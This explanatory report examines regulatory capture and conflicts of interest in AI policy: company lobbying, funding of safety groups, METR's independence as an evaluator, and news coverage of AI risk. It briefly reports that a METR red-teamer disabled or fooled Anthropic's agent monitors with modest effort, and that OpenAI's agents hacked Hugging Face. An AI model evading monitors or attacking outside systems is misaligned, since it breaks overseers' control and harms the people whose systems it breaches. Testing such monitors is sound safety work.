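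The study can't rule out capture by other means. A company might cite little in public because it can explain its position to officials in private, testify to Congress or offer legislators a draft. Tran and colleagues couldn't measure whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the consultations have not led to a rule. They cite earlier research on other subjects that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came without any change to the binding text.

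### Capture patterns in the news

News stories cover some activity that comments leave out. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues analysed 100 stories published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances of 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*.

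Two patterns, "narrative capture" and "elusion of law", were especially common. In narrative capture, companies try to influence officials by shaping how people talk about an issue, for example by arguing that regulation stifles innovation. Elusion of law covers violations and disputed interpretations of competition, privacy, copyright and labour law. The researchers also found former policymakers working for AI companies, donations to political parties, and officials who owned shares in companies they regulated.

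A count like this shows which methods companies use, but not how often the methods work. Reporters tend to cover the striking cases, as they do with broken promises. The stories also come from periods of intense bargaining, when lobbying peaks. Some of the patterns can fit legitimate conduct too, since a company that says a rule would stifle innovation may believe it and may be right. One of the researchers said they could not draw a causal link between companies' attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power.

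Evidence of influence would have to trace how a particular rule changed. If officials dropped an audit requirement a week after meeting a company that objected to it, and no other group had complained, the meeting would be a likely cause. Even then, the objection might have been sound. Tran and colleagues, citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, note that a rule matching one group's wishes isn't enough to establish capture.

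### Do companies ask for rules that would hurt their rivals?

The most prominent accusation of capture in AI concerns companies that ask for regulation. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). His argument is about law, and is separate from the claim that warnings are a form of marketing. Set out in full, it has five premises:

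1. Leading AI companies warn that AI is dangerous and ask for rules.
2. Following the rules would cost a small company almost as much as a large one.
3. The rules would apply to smaller rivals and to the makers of open models.
4. Leading companies would gain more from weaker competition than they would spend on compliance.
5. They are asking for the rules because of that gain.

*Against AI Regulatory Capture* (Townhall, 2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airlines in 40 years, as an earlier example of regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) draws on the economists George Stigler and Mancur Olson to explain why capture happens. A few companies each gain a great deal from a favourable rule and organise to get it, while millions of customers each lose too little to fight back.

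Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed five elements of a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on how quickly AI can help to build its successor, and government control over the pace of the most advanced development. Sacks replied that these were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", according to an Axios column reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He is right that a fixed cost burdens a large company less than a small one. A $5 million audit would cost 0.01% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, and 25% for a start-up with revenue of $20 million.

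### Would the rules reach small companies?

The start-up pays only if the law applies to it. Sacks said that Anthropic's lobbyists wanted the rules to cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that leading models use about 10²⁷, which is 100 times as many. Sacks also said that a start-up that adapted an open model above the threshold would presumably have to follow all the rules, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*.

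A bipartisan bill that members of Congress introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, uses a higher line and puts most of the burden on large companies:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish information and report incidents |
| Large | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years | Annual independent audit |
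| Very large | Had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

About five companies would be in the top group, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The start-up in the example would not need an audit, although it might have to publish information and report incidents if it trained a large enough model. So the bill doesn't fit Sacks's description, but that doesn't show what Anthropic's lobbyists asked for in private.

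Investors in start-ups have reason to study the details of AI regulation. Andreessen Horowitz argues in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* that many thresholds fail to exempt the small developers they are supposed to protect. A fixed threshold for computing power, for instance, will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. The firm invests in start-ups and would profit if they were exempt, but its point about thresholds doesn't depend on its motives.

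A shortage of assessors could also cause delays. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by Amuse on X, warns that a growing company could run out of money while it waits for one of a few licensed organisations to assess it. The bill requires a yearly official review of whether there are enough of these organisations.

### Would the leading companies gain?

The leading companies have a strong commercial reason to want restrictions on open models, which often cost customers less. Many of the best open models are Chinese. In September 2026 Mozilla estimated that open models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned US policymakers about powerful Chinese open models. In July, Sacks said that a proposal to label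 such models as products of intellectual property theft would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development, as ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports.

A rule that restrains a company's rivals can also protect the public. People have removed the training that makes some open models refuse harmful requests and then shared the altered versions online. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the companies appealing for a slowdown had both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety". She called the timing of their appeals very suspicious.

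Other critics have drawn conclusions from the timing. In September, Karpf noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In December, OhmyNews suggested that Anthropic wanted a slowdown because Google's new Gemini 4 was catching up. A leader might want to protect its position whether its lead is secure or shrinking, but an explanation that fits both cases is hard to disprove.

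Amodei's plan would also have a downside for Anthropic. He proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next one. A US law couldn't impose this wait on Chinese developers, so a company with a four-month lead over them might lose much of that lead. But he also supports export controls that would slow those developers by limiting their access to advanced chips.

His position on liability is stronger evidence against the accusation. In September, Townhall argued that he had proposed audits, which large companies can easily afford, but not liability, which grows with the harm a product does. In November he wrote, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that complying with a new AI law should not protect companies from lawsuits when they fail to take reasonable care. He also wrote that states should remain free to set stricter rules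 in most areas. A company that only wanted a barrier against competitors would have little reason to accept either the lawsuits or the stricter state rules.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how selfish and principled people can support the same law. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to support the bans, and the bootleggers had money to spend in support of them.

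Bootleggers' support for a law closing liquor shops is a reason to examine the law's details, because bootleggers would want the shops closed but would not want the police to look for illegal sellers. Their support doesn't show that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol. In AI, people who fear catastrophe resemble the Baptists, and a company that would gain from a barrier to competition resembles the bootleggers. One company, or even one person, can be both, so Anthropic could profit from a rule and still support it for other reasons.

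The election records weaken the idea of a joint plan by the leading companies. If OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to use fear to get rules that would shut out competitors, their money should have gone to the same side. Instead, Anthropic funded opposition to the network that OpenAI's president and one of OpenAI's investors funded. The records don't rule out that either company sought an advantage on its own.

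Companies could also try to capture regulation by weakening it. A mild national law that overrode stricter state laws would help every large developer without necessarily hurting small ones. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal explained how national law would override state laws in far more detail than how danger would be measured or who would assess it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's lobbyists have reportedly supported provisions of the FRONTIER Act, which would override some state laws. Mowshowitz worries that companies could satisfy a requirement for risk assessments without becoming safer. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with California's law and keeps a separate one as its actual policy.

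### Why not slow down without a law?

Sacks had made a different objection in September, when Amodei published the first part of his essay. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were so frightening. He wrote that they didn't need anyone's permission because their two companies led the field. If they made new regulation a condition of slowing down, he added, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

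Anthropic has since delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks and postponed some releases. A company that delayed for much longer would risk losing its place to a less careful rival, as models of AI races describe. Sacks's answer was that the two leading companies could simply agree not to build superintelligence. But such an agreement might break US competition law, and he also told them to stop asking for an exemption. A law that applied to every leading company would avoid both problems, so a sincere company in a race would ask for one too.

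Anthropic's lobbying requests could help show whether the company is sincere or seeking an advantage. If its lobbyists ask Congress for audits, full liability and a threshold that exempts start-ups, their requests match Amodei's essay. If they ask for the 10²⁵ threshold without an exemption, Sacks has a much stronger case. US lobbying reports may not show which they asked for, because companies must list the bills they lobbied on and how much they spent, but not the changes they requested.

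## Funding records of advocacy groups and independent evaluators

Groups that scrutinise AI companies also depend on outside funding, and many of their grants are public. Donor records show who could pressure a group by withdrawing support, but not whether anyone did. Outsiders can also compare donors with verdicts in the case of METR, one of the few evaluators working inside AI companies.

### A field that one foundation built

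Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for much of the early work on catastrophic AI risk. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, it began an AI programme in 2016 and quickly became the field's main grant-maker. It had given $330 million by 2023. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The grants paid for courses, fellowships, conferences, university research and new institutes, so a young researcher could train, enter the field and find a job on money from a single source. Campos works in the field himself, as the founder of SaferAI, the non-profit that scored companies' safety frameworks.

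More recent figures cover individual organisations. Those below come from Epoch AI's *Support us*, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) and *Updates*, and a secondary source, Longterm Wiki's *Funding Round* (2026).

| Recipient | Donor | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI | Coefficient Giving | $22.7 million | Up to October 2026 |
| METR | The Audacious Project, a joint fund that the conference organiser TED hosts | About $17 million | October 2024 |
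| METR | All donors | About $71 million in commitments | Six months to August 2026 |
| AI Now Institute, which studies present harms | Humanity AI, a joint fund of several foundations | $2 million | February 2026 |

In six months, donors promised METR more than a fifth of what Open Philanthropy had given the whole field by 2023. Funding has grown, and it may now come from more people. But METR's list of donors doesn't include amounts, so outsiders can't tell whether one donor provides most of METR's money.

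### How a main donor can narrow an agenda

Funders in this field try to estimate a grant's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff give the example of a researcher, Alice, whose question ten other teams are also studying. A grant to Alice adds little, because another team would probably have found her result anyway.

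Open Philanthropy once gave OpenAI $30 million. Critics think the grant helped OpenAI speed up a dangerous technology. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some influence over its approach to safety. Their reasoning is sensible, but it relies on guesses about what would have happened without the grant, which nobody can check.

If one donor dominates, its guesses decide what gets studied. Suppose any funder has a 70% chance of rejecting a worthwhile but unfashionable topic. The topic would go unfunded 70% of the time with a single funder, but only 17% of the time (0.7⁵) with five who judge independently. Five funders who read the same blogs and trust the same advisers would do little better than one. Campos and Schiff cite critics who describe AI safety as a "near-monoculture".

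A dominant donor can also withdraw its support. In 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would stop funding several areas, which together had received less than 5% of its grants. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, said that it had lost its largest funder as a result. A cut that is small for the donor can remove most of a grantee's budget. Groups that depend on one donor therefore have a reason to drop proposals it might dislike, and grant records would not reveal that they had done so.

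Donors have also favoured technical research over campaigning. Campos and Schiff contrast this with the climate and animal welfare movements, whose members presented their causes as social problems early on. The donors' backgrounds in technology and academic philosophy may explain some of the preference. So may US tax law, which limits lobbying by charities, bars them from supporting candidates, and prevents private foundations from earmarking grants for lobbying. The preference has weakened since ChatGPT came out. Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its grants for policy work, and more people in the field began to campaign publicly for a pause.

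### Critics with other donors

The AI Now Institute focuses on harms that AI is already causing and on the power of the companies that sell it, and it accepts no money from those companies. Its $2 million grant came through the MacArthur Foundation, one of ten foundations that set up Humanity AI in 2025 with a plan to spend $500 million over five years. AI safety and AI ethics researchers therefore often have different funders, as well as attending different conferences, although the Packard Foundation supports both Humanity AI and METR.

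Groups that refuse company money avoid one conflict of interest but still have others. AI Now has to persuade foundations that AI is already doing harm, much as a safety group has to persuade its donors that catastrophe is possible. Large foundations also tend to invest their endowments partly in technology shares, so their grants to a critic of Google may depend slightly on Google's profits.

Epoch AI accepts grants and also has contracts with government agencies and large AI companies, including Google. It created FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, with OpenAI. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems, but many of the mathematicians who wrote them didn't know this until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from telling them earlier, and Epoch AI later said that it should have negotiated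 harder for openness. The funding didn't make the problems any easier, but readers who didn't know about it lacked a fact they needed to judge OpenAI's impressive score.

### METR's rules about money

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded METR in 2022. METR's funding comes mainly from donations, along with a small contract to advise the European AI Office. It has never accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

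The rule on employees used to be looser. Barnes wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. She cited this as one example of how METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

METR accepts free use of AI companies' models and describes the amount as significant. An evaluator may run a model for thousands of hours, which would be expensive at customer prices. A company could end this free access without breaking any financial commitment.

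The companies also compete with METR for staff. Barnes wrote that their soaring pay made it harder for METR to recruit, and in 2026 she said it was still struggling to hire enough researchers despite its new funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. An evaluator's next employer could therefore be the company they are evaluating. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that during METR's largest investigation of Anthropic, one of the co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. METR disclosed the offer and now requires anyone in that position to withdraw from the project. It also said that none of its employees owned shares in Anthropic at the time.

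Friendships and marriages are harder to regulate. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. According to Mother Jones, METR disclosed in May that several of its people were socially close to employees of AI companies.

### The allegation about Anthropic shares

On 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei called for evaluators to work inside AI companies, the writer Kevin Bass (2026) accused METR of depending on Anthropic's success. His post on X drew nearly 5 million views within days. He argued that Dustin Moskovitz's foundation holds billions of dollars in Anthropic shares and pays for the organisations that support METR, so METR would put its own funding at risk by damaging the company. He also alleged that the same money pays for alarming journalism about AI.

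Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* collected the replies and some of the records, without judging whether the allegation was true. Each link in the argument needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz's foundation owns Anthropic shares | Moskovitz says so, but Good Ventures' latest available tax filing doesn't name Anthropic | Confirmed by the owner only |
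| The shares are worth more than $7.7 billion | Forbes estimated the stake at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, or $7.7 billion at its May valuation of $965 billion | An upper limit, not a known value |
| They make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio | The filing shows $10.1 billion in total assets and doesn't list private holdings by name | Unverified |
| Good Ventures' money supports METR | METR's list of donors names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but it is incomplete and includes pooled funds | Unverified |
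| METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" | METR takes free use of models from AI companies, but no payment | False as worded |

The claim about the portfolio may rest on figures from different dates. Forbes valued the stake at only $500 million in November 2025. If the filing included it at about that price, the foundation's other assets were worth $9.6 billion. Adding a stake of $7.7 billion gives a total of $17.3 billion, and the shares would make up 45% of that. Anthropic's IPO in November raised its value further, so the claim could have become true since Bass made it.

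Moskovitz replied that the shares are all in the foundation and bring him "no personal benefit". That answers a charge of personal profit, but the foundation can still give away more if the shares rise. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, replied that the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving. This defence is also weak because Coefficient Giving recommends how to spend Good Ventures' money, so it hardly matters to a grantee which of the two owns the shares. Someone pointed out in reply to Berger that Coefficient Giving's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic with her brother Dario.

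Bass could have documented a more direct link between Anthropic's investors and METR. METR's list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn. Anthropic named Schmidt, Tallinn and Moskovitz among its investors when it announced its first large funding round in 2021. The announcement can't show whether Schmidt and Tallinn have kept their shares, and METR's list doesn't show how much either organisation gave.

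Even if every link held, Anthropic's share price would have little effect on METR. If a harsh review lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, a stake of $7.7 billion would lose $77 million. If METR received 1% of everything the foundation gave away, its share of that loss would be $770,000, or about 1% of what METR raised in six months. A donor who stopped giving out of anger at a review could do far more damage, but Bass's evidence doesn't show that any donor has threatened this.

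METR told Mother Jones that it refuses money from AI companies because it considers it extremely important to minimise pressure from professional, material and social connections to them. Every evaluator would say something similar, so the policy alone can't establish that METR is independent, and its published verdicts are better evidence.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic

METR published at least three critical reviews in 2026, each covering part of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risks from its own models. We would expect lenient reviews if METR were protecting Anthropic.

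In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research.

The October review concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophe had been low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, and did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments, but did not alter its conclusions.

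In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The last two reviews criticised Anthropic within a month of its flotation, which suggests that METR was not trying to protect the company's share price. METR had also embarrassed Anthropic in the spring, when a METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company testing the software that monitors AI agents for misbehaviour. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors "with modest effort", according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), though monitors that could also see the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

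One adverse verdict shows that METR can criticise Anthropic, but it is weaker evidence that METR doesn't hold back. Suppose an impartial evaluator would find fault with half of Anthropic's reports and a captive one with a tenth. A reader who initially thought METR equally likely to be either should be 83% confident that it is impartial after one adverse verdict. But a captive evaluator might criticise the reasoning in, say, 40% of reports and still accept every conclusion. The same verdict would then raise the reader's confidence only from 50% to 56%.

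METR's October and November reviews follow that pattern, since both found fault with Anthropic's case but agreed that the risk was low. An honest evaluator would have written the same thing if the risk really was low. The most damaging verdict for Anthropic would be that a model was too dangerous to keep using, and we could only learn whether METR would deliver it if METR reviewed a model that dangerous.

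Bass's theory implies that METR should be gentler with Anthropic than with companies in which its donors own nothing. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in early 2026, which allows a fairer test. Reviewers who didn't know which company was which could read the evidence on each and say how severe the verdict should be. If METR's verdicts were consistently milder than the reviewers' for Anthropic but not for the other companies, the allegation would have real support.

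Another problem with Bass's theory is that it would fit either a reassuring review or an alarming one, because he claims both that METR must protect Anthropic and that it gains when AI seems more frightening. METR's November investigation was alarming, because it estimated that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. METR's staff had not expected this. Ryan Greenblatt, one of its researchers, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Their surprise makes it less likely that they invented the result, though they could still be wrong. OpenAI measured something similar in its own models later that month and found only a small increase.

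### Terms for evaluators inside the companies

METR based its October review only on Anthropic's report and wrote it under the older terms, which included a veto. Five days before METR published the review, Anthropic announced much better terms for METR's six embedded staff. In November, OpenAI announced its own scheme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The details of Anthropic's terms below come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

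| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Levels of risk, incidents and the company's practices | Agreed separately with each assessor |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and, normally, model architecture | Internal messages, according to a safety researcher |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require cuts in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
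| Delay | No right to delay reported | OpenAI can request one |
| Publication | No veto, and METR can object publicly to cuts | Assessors publish independently |

METR's terms at Anthropic are stronger mainly because of its access and its right to object. If METR thinks Anthropic has cut too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was cut. But SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons, is on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels and needs approval to publish.

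A delay can matter as much as a redaction. If an assessor finds a serious flaw two weeks before a launch and agrees to wait 60 days before publishing, customers will have used the model for more than six weeks before they can read about the flaw. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an assessor who hopes to work with the company again may find it hard to refuse.

Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, found that both companies had sought significant power over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. That fear is reasonable, since METR works at both companies. So METR keeps its embedded team separate, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team sees. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that all developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication.

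### Why access can matter as much as money

METR has many donors and could look for another if one left. An evaluator can also build up savings in case it loses a donor. But only Anthropic can let METR see Anthropic's unreleased models, internal messages and training records, so METR could not replace that access if Anthropic withdrew it.

In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR stressed that its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude were informal pilots and should not be considered audits. By early 2026, it was testing the most capable internal models at four companies. Its influence now depends much more on keeping access to such models than it did when it mainly studied public ones.

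For an investigation METR published in November, four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic working out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed from the public version some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's account of what the missing evidence showed.

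In its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), METR judged such cuts by considering how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were convincing, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected METR's conclusions. These checks help readers only if METR is willing to object to a bad cut, so a sceptic would want to know how often it has objected and how the company responded.

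Readers have to rely on METR's judgement even when Anthropic removes nothing. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An evaluator who is slightly too kind about a model's intentions therefore can't be caught the way an accountant who misreports a bank balance can, by checking the number. This makes independence more important in AI than in fields with better measurements.

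Evaluators' independence would matter less if more evidence were public, because outsiders could check the reasoning themselves. Cotra wants much more evidence published. Companies can't publish everything without helping criminals or rivals, but a regulator could see what they withhold. Evaluators' access currently depends largely on each company's policy. A regulator could guarantee access by law and choose the evaluators, so that no company could punish a harsh review by ending access.

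### Subpoenas to critics

Companies can also put pressure on groups that they don't admit or fund. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, as part of its defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring. It said it wanted to find out whether Musk was behind its critics.

A sheriff's deputy delivered one of these demands to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the advocacy group Encode and the critic of Anthropic mentioned earlier. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators about SB 53, the safety law Encode was supporting at the time. OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project, which had checked whether companies published their safety frameworks. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI had asked for information about the group's donors and about everyone the group had talked to about the restructuring,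 and that insurers were afterwards unwilling to cover it. Both men said Musk did not fund their work.

OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk's involvement. Encode had filed a brief supporting his attempt to stop the restructuring, and he has funded AI safety work before, including a $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. If he had secretly organised the criticism, that might have been relevant to the case. It is less clear why a dispute about OpenAI's corporate structure required messages about a state safety bill. OpenAI's own head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, said publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great.

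A legal demand also costs a small group far more, relative to its income, than it costs the company. A $100,000 legal bill would take a fifth of a $500,000 yearly budget. Donors who value their privacy may stop giving to groups whose records could end up in court. Encode and The Midas Project both kept speaking out, but other groups may have avoided criticising OpenAI after seeing what happened to those two.

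### Money from newly rich staff

Non-profits working on AI risk may soon have a very different group of donors. Many employees of AI companies own shares they can sell once their companies go public, and some have said for years that they plan to give much of the money away. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to donate 80% of theirs. If 1,000 employees each had shares worth $10 million and gave away a tenth, they would donate $1 billion, about three times what Open Philanthropy gave the field up to 2023.

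This could reduce the field's dependence on Moskovitz. A thousand donors would probably back some ideas that one foundation had turned down. But they would still have a lot in common, since they would have worked for a handful of companies in one city and become rich from AI.

There may also be too few groups ready to take the money. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that only a handful of AI safety organisations in Washington have the experience and contacts to use large political gifts, and that most follow the same strategy. In 2026 two members of Congress published a draft law that would have strengthened federal safety rules and overridden many state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against one of its sponsors. Leicht thinks that a politician who cares about safety but disagrees with these groups on other matters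 would learn to avoid the subject. He admits that he liked the draft, and he considers the groups' strategy reasonable in itself, but he objects that no well-funded safety group was pursuing the opposite one.

Donors who keep their shares have a conflict of interest that those who sell do not. An employee who plans to give away $10 million in Anthropic stock has less to give if a campaign group persuades Congress to delay the company's next model. The employee might support that group anyway, but the group would know where its money came from. Once the employee sells the shares and puts the cash in a charitable fund, a delay no longer affects the gift. Non-profits could therefore ask donors to sell before they give.

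METR's ban on gifts from frontier company employees will keep some of this money out, but its published wording doesn't mention former employees who kept their shares. The ban is also hard to apply to gifts made through a pooled fund, where the original donor's name may never appear.

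## News analyses and experiments on attention to AI risk

Donors, customers, voters and hiring committees rarely choose people or organizations they have never heard of, so people who work on AI risk compete for attention as well as money. Researchers have studied what newspapers print about AI and how readers react to warnings, but they have less evidence on why people issue the warnings.

### What attention buys

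Companies use attention to attract investors and customers, while advocates use it to raise donations and get meetings with politicians. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and a researcher left Anthropic with a public warning, the author Nate Soares arranged to see one member of Congress about AI. About six members came, according to a report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, thezvi.

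Academics gain citations and speaking invitations from attention to AI risk, and news outlets gain readers. The news site Zeteo published an essay by Soares arguing that AI threatens humanity, and the next day it published *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026), by a technology critic who thinks companies exaggerate the threat. Zeteo put an appeal for paid subscriptions above Marx's essay, so it could make money from readers on either side.

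The same exaggeration can benefit several groups at once. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that AI researchers often give a narrow technical meaning to a word that suggests something grander. In one well-known paper on getting models to write out intermediate steps before answering, the researchers left open whether the model was really reasoning but still put "Elicits Reasoning" in the title.

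A word with both a technical and an everyday meaning can make research look new to reviewers, set a product apart from its rivals, give a journalist a better story and suggest growth to investors. If someone objects, experts can fall back on the technical meaning. LaCroix and colleagues call this practice "glosslighting", but they don't measure how much anyone gains from it.

### What newspapers print about AI

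*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examines 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022. Three trained graduate students recorded whom each article cited, whether it stressed benefits or costs, and whether it expressed very grand hopes for the technology.

Most articles contained no such hopes, and more expressed disappointment that AI had fallen short of earlier promises. Nine in ten dealt mainly with the present. Benefits were more prominent in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%, but the gap comes mostly from the *Wall Street Journal*, which published 100 of the articles. If each newspaper counted equally, the figures would be 42% and 40%.

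The tone depended heavily on whom the reporter cited:

| People cited | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

People with a stake in AI include university researchers who write or speak about systems they are building. People with a stake may well make the coverage more positive, but an article's subject also affects whom the reporter calls. A reporter covering a product launch will call the company, and one investigating a biased algorithm will call its critics. Comparing several newspapers' articles on the same event would help separate the influence of the sources from that of the subject.

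Reporters seem to have some choice. Even when the *New York Times* cited only people with a stake, it stressed costs in 38% of those articles, compared with 7% at the *Wall Street Journal*.

Vicsek and colleagues' period ended a few months before ChatGPT came out, and only a few of their articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, cover a later period, from January 2022 to October 2024. They collected English-language news from 27 countries and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find and classify the harms it described. Of 42,853 articles, 16,312 described at least one harm or risk:

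| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Harm to society, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Violations of law and rights, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Effects on the mind, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Dangerous or abusive content | 8.3% |
| Threats to humanity's existence | 7.2% |
| Environmental damage | 1.9% |

Articles that mentioned existential risk therefore made up less than 3% of all the AI news in the sample. In a test on 1,060 harms that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4o put about 15% in a clearly wrong category. Errors on that scale are unlikely to explain the gap between 50.6% and 7.2%, but they could easily change the order of close categories such as dangerous content and existential risk.

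Allaham and colleagues could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls. They also counted a front-page story the same as a brief mention. Their data end almost two years before the alarm of September 2026, so coverage may have changed a lot since then.

Journalists look less careful in older research. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen describes a 2018 study by the Reuters Institute at Oxford, which he directed. Nearly 60% of British articles about AI were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen also cites a review of 30 studies from various countries, most of which found that coverage was largely positive. He concludes that reporters tend to follow the industry's lead and often take its claims at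 face value.

Nielsen and Vicsek et al. disagree about hype partly because they mean different things by it. Nielsen thinks even a calm article contributes to hype if it repeats a company's claims without checking them. Vicsek et al. look for grand language and a rise in the number of articles. An unexciting report on a hospital's new diagnostic software could therefore be hype by Nielsen's standard but not by theirs.

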